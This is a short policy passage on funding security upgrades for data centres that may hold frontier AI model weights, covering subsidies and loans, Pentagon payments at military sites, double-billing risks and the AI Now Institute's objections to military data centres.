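Whether to subsidise the small operator's upgrade depends largely on what its tenants store at the site. If none of them keeps frontier weights there, the expensive measures may be unnecessary. If one does, moving its model to a secure site could cost less than the upgrade. If the secure sites are full, aid might be worthwhile, preferably as a loan with a contribution from the tenant.

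The Pentagon is a customer at the military site, so paying more for a safer service is not really a subsidy. But the company could charge for the same shielding twice, in its contract and in a grant application, so an auditor would need to see both. The Pentagon's money would also do little good if the same model were poorly guarded at commercial sites.

The AI Now Institute would object to some military sites regardless of who paid for them. If Congress allows data centres on federal land at all, the institute wants them publicly owned and closed to weapons research and other work for the defence industry.
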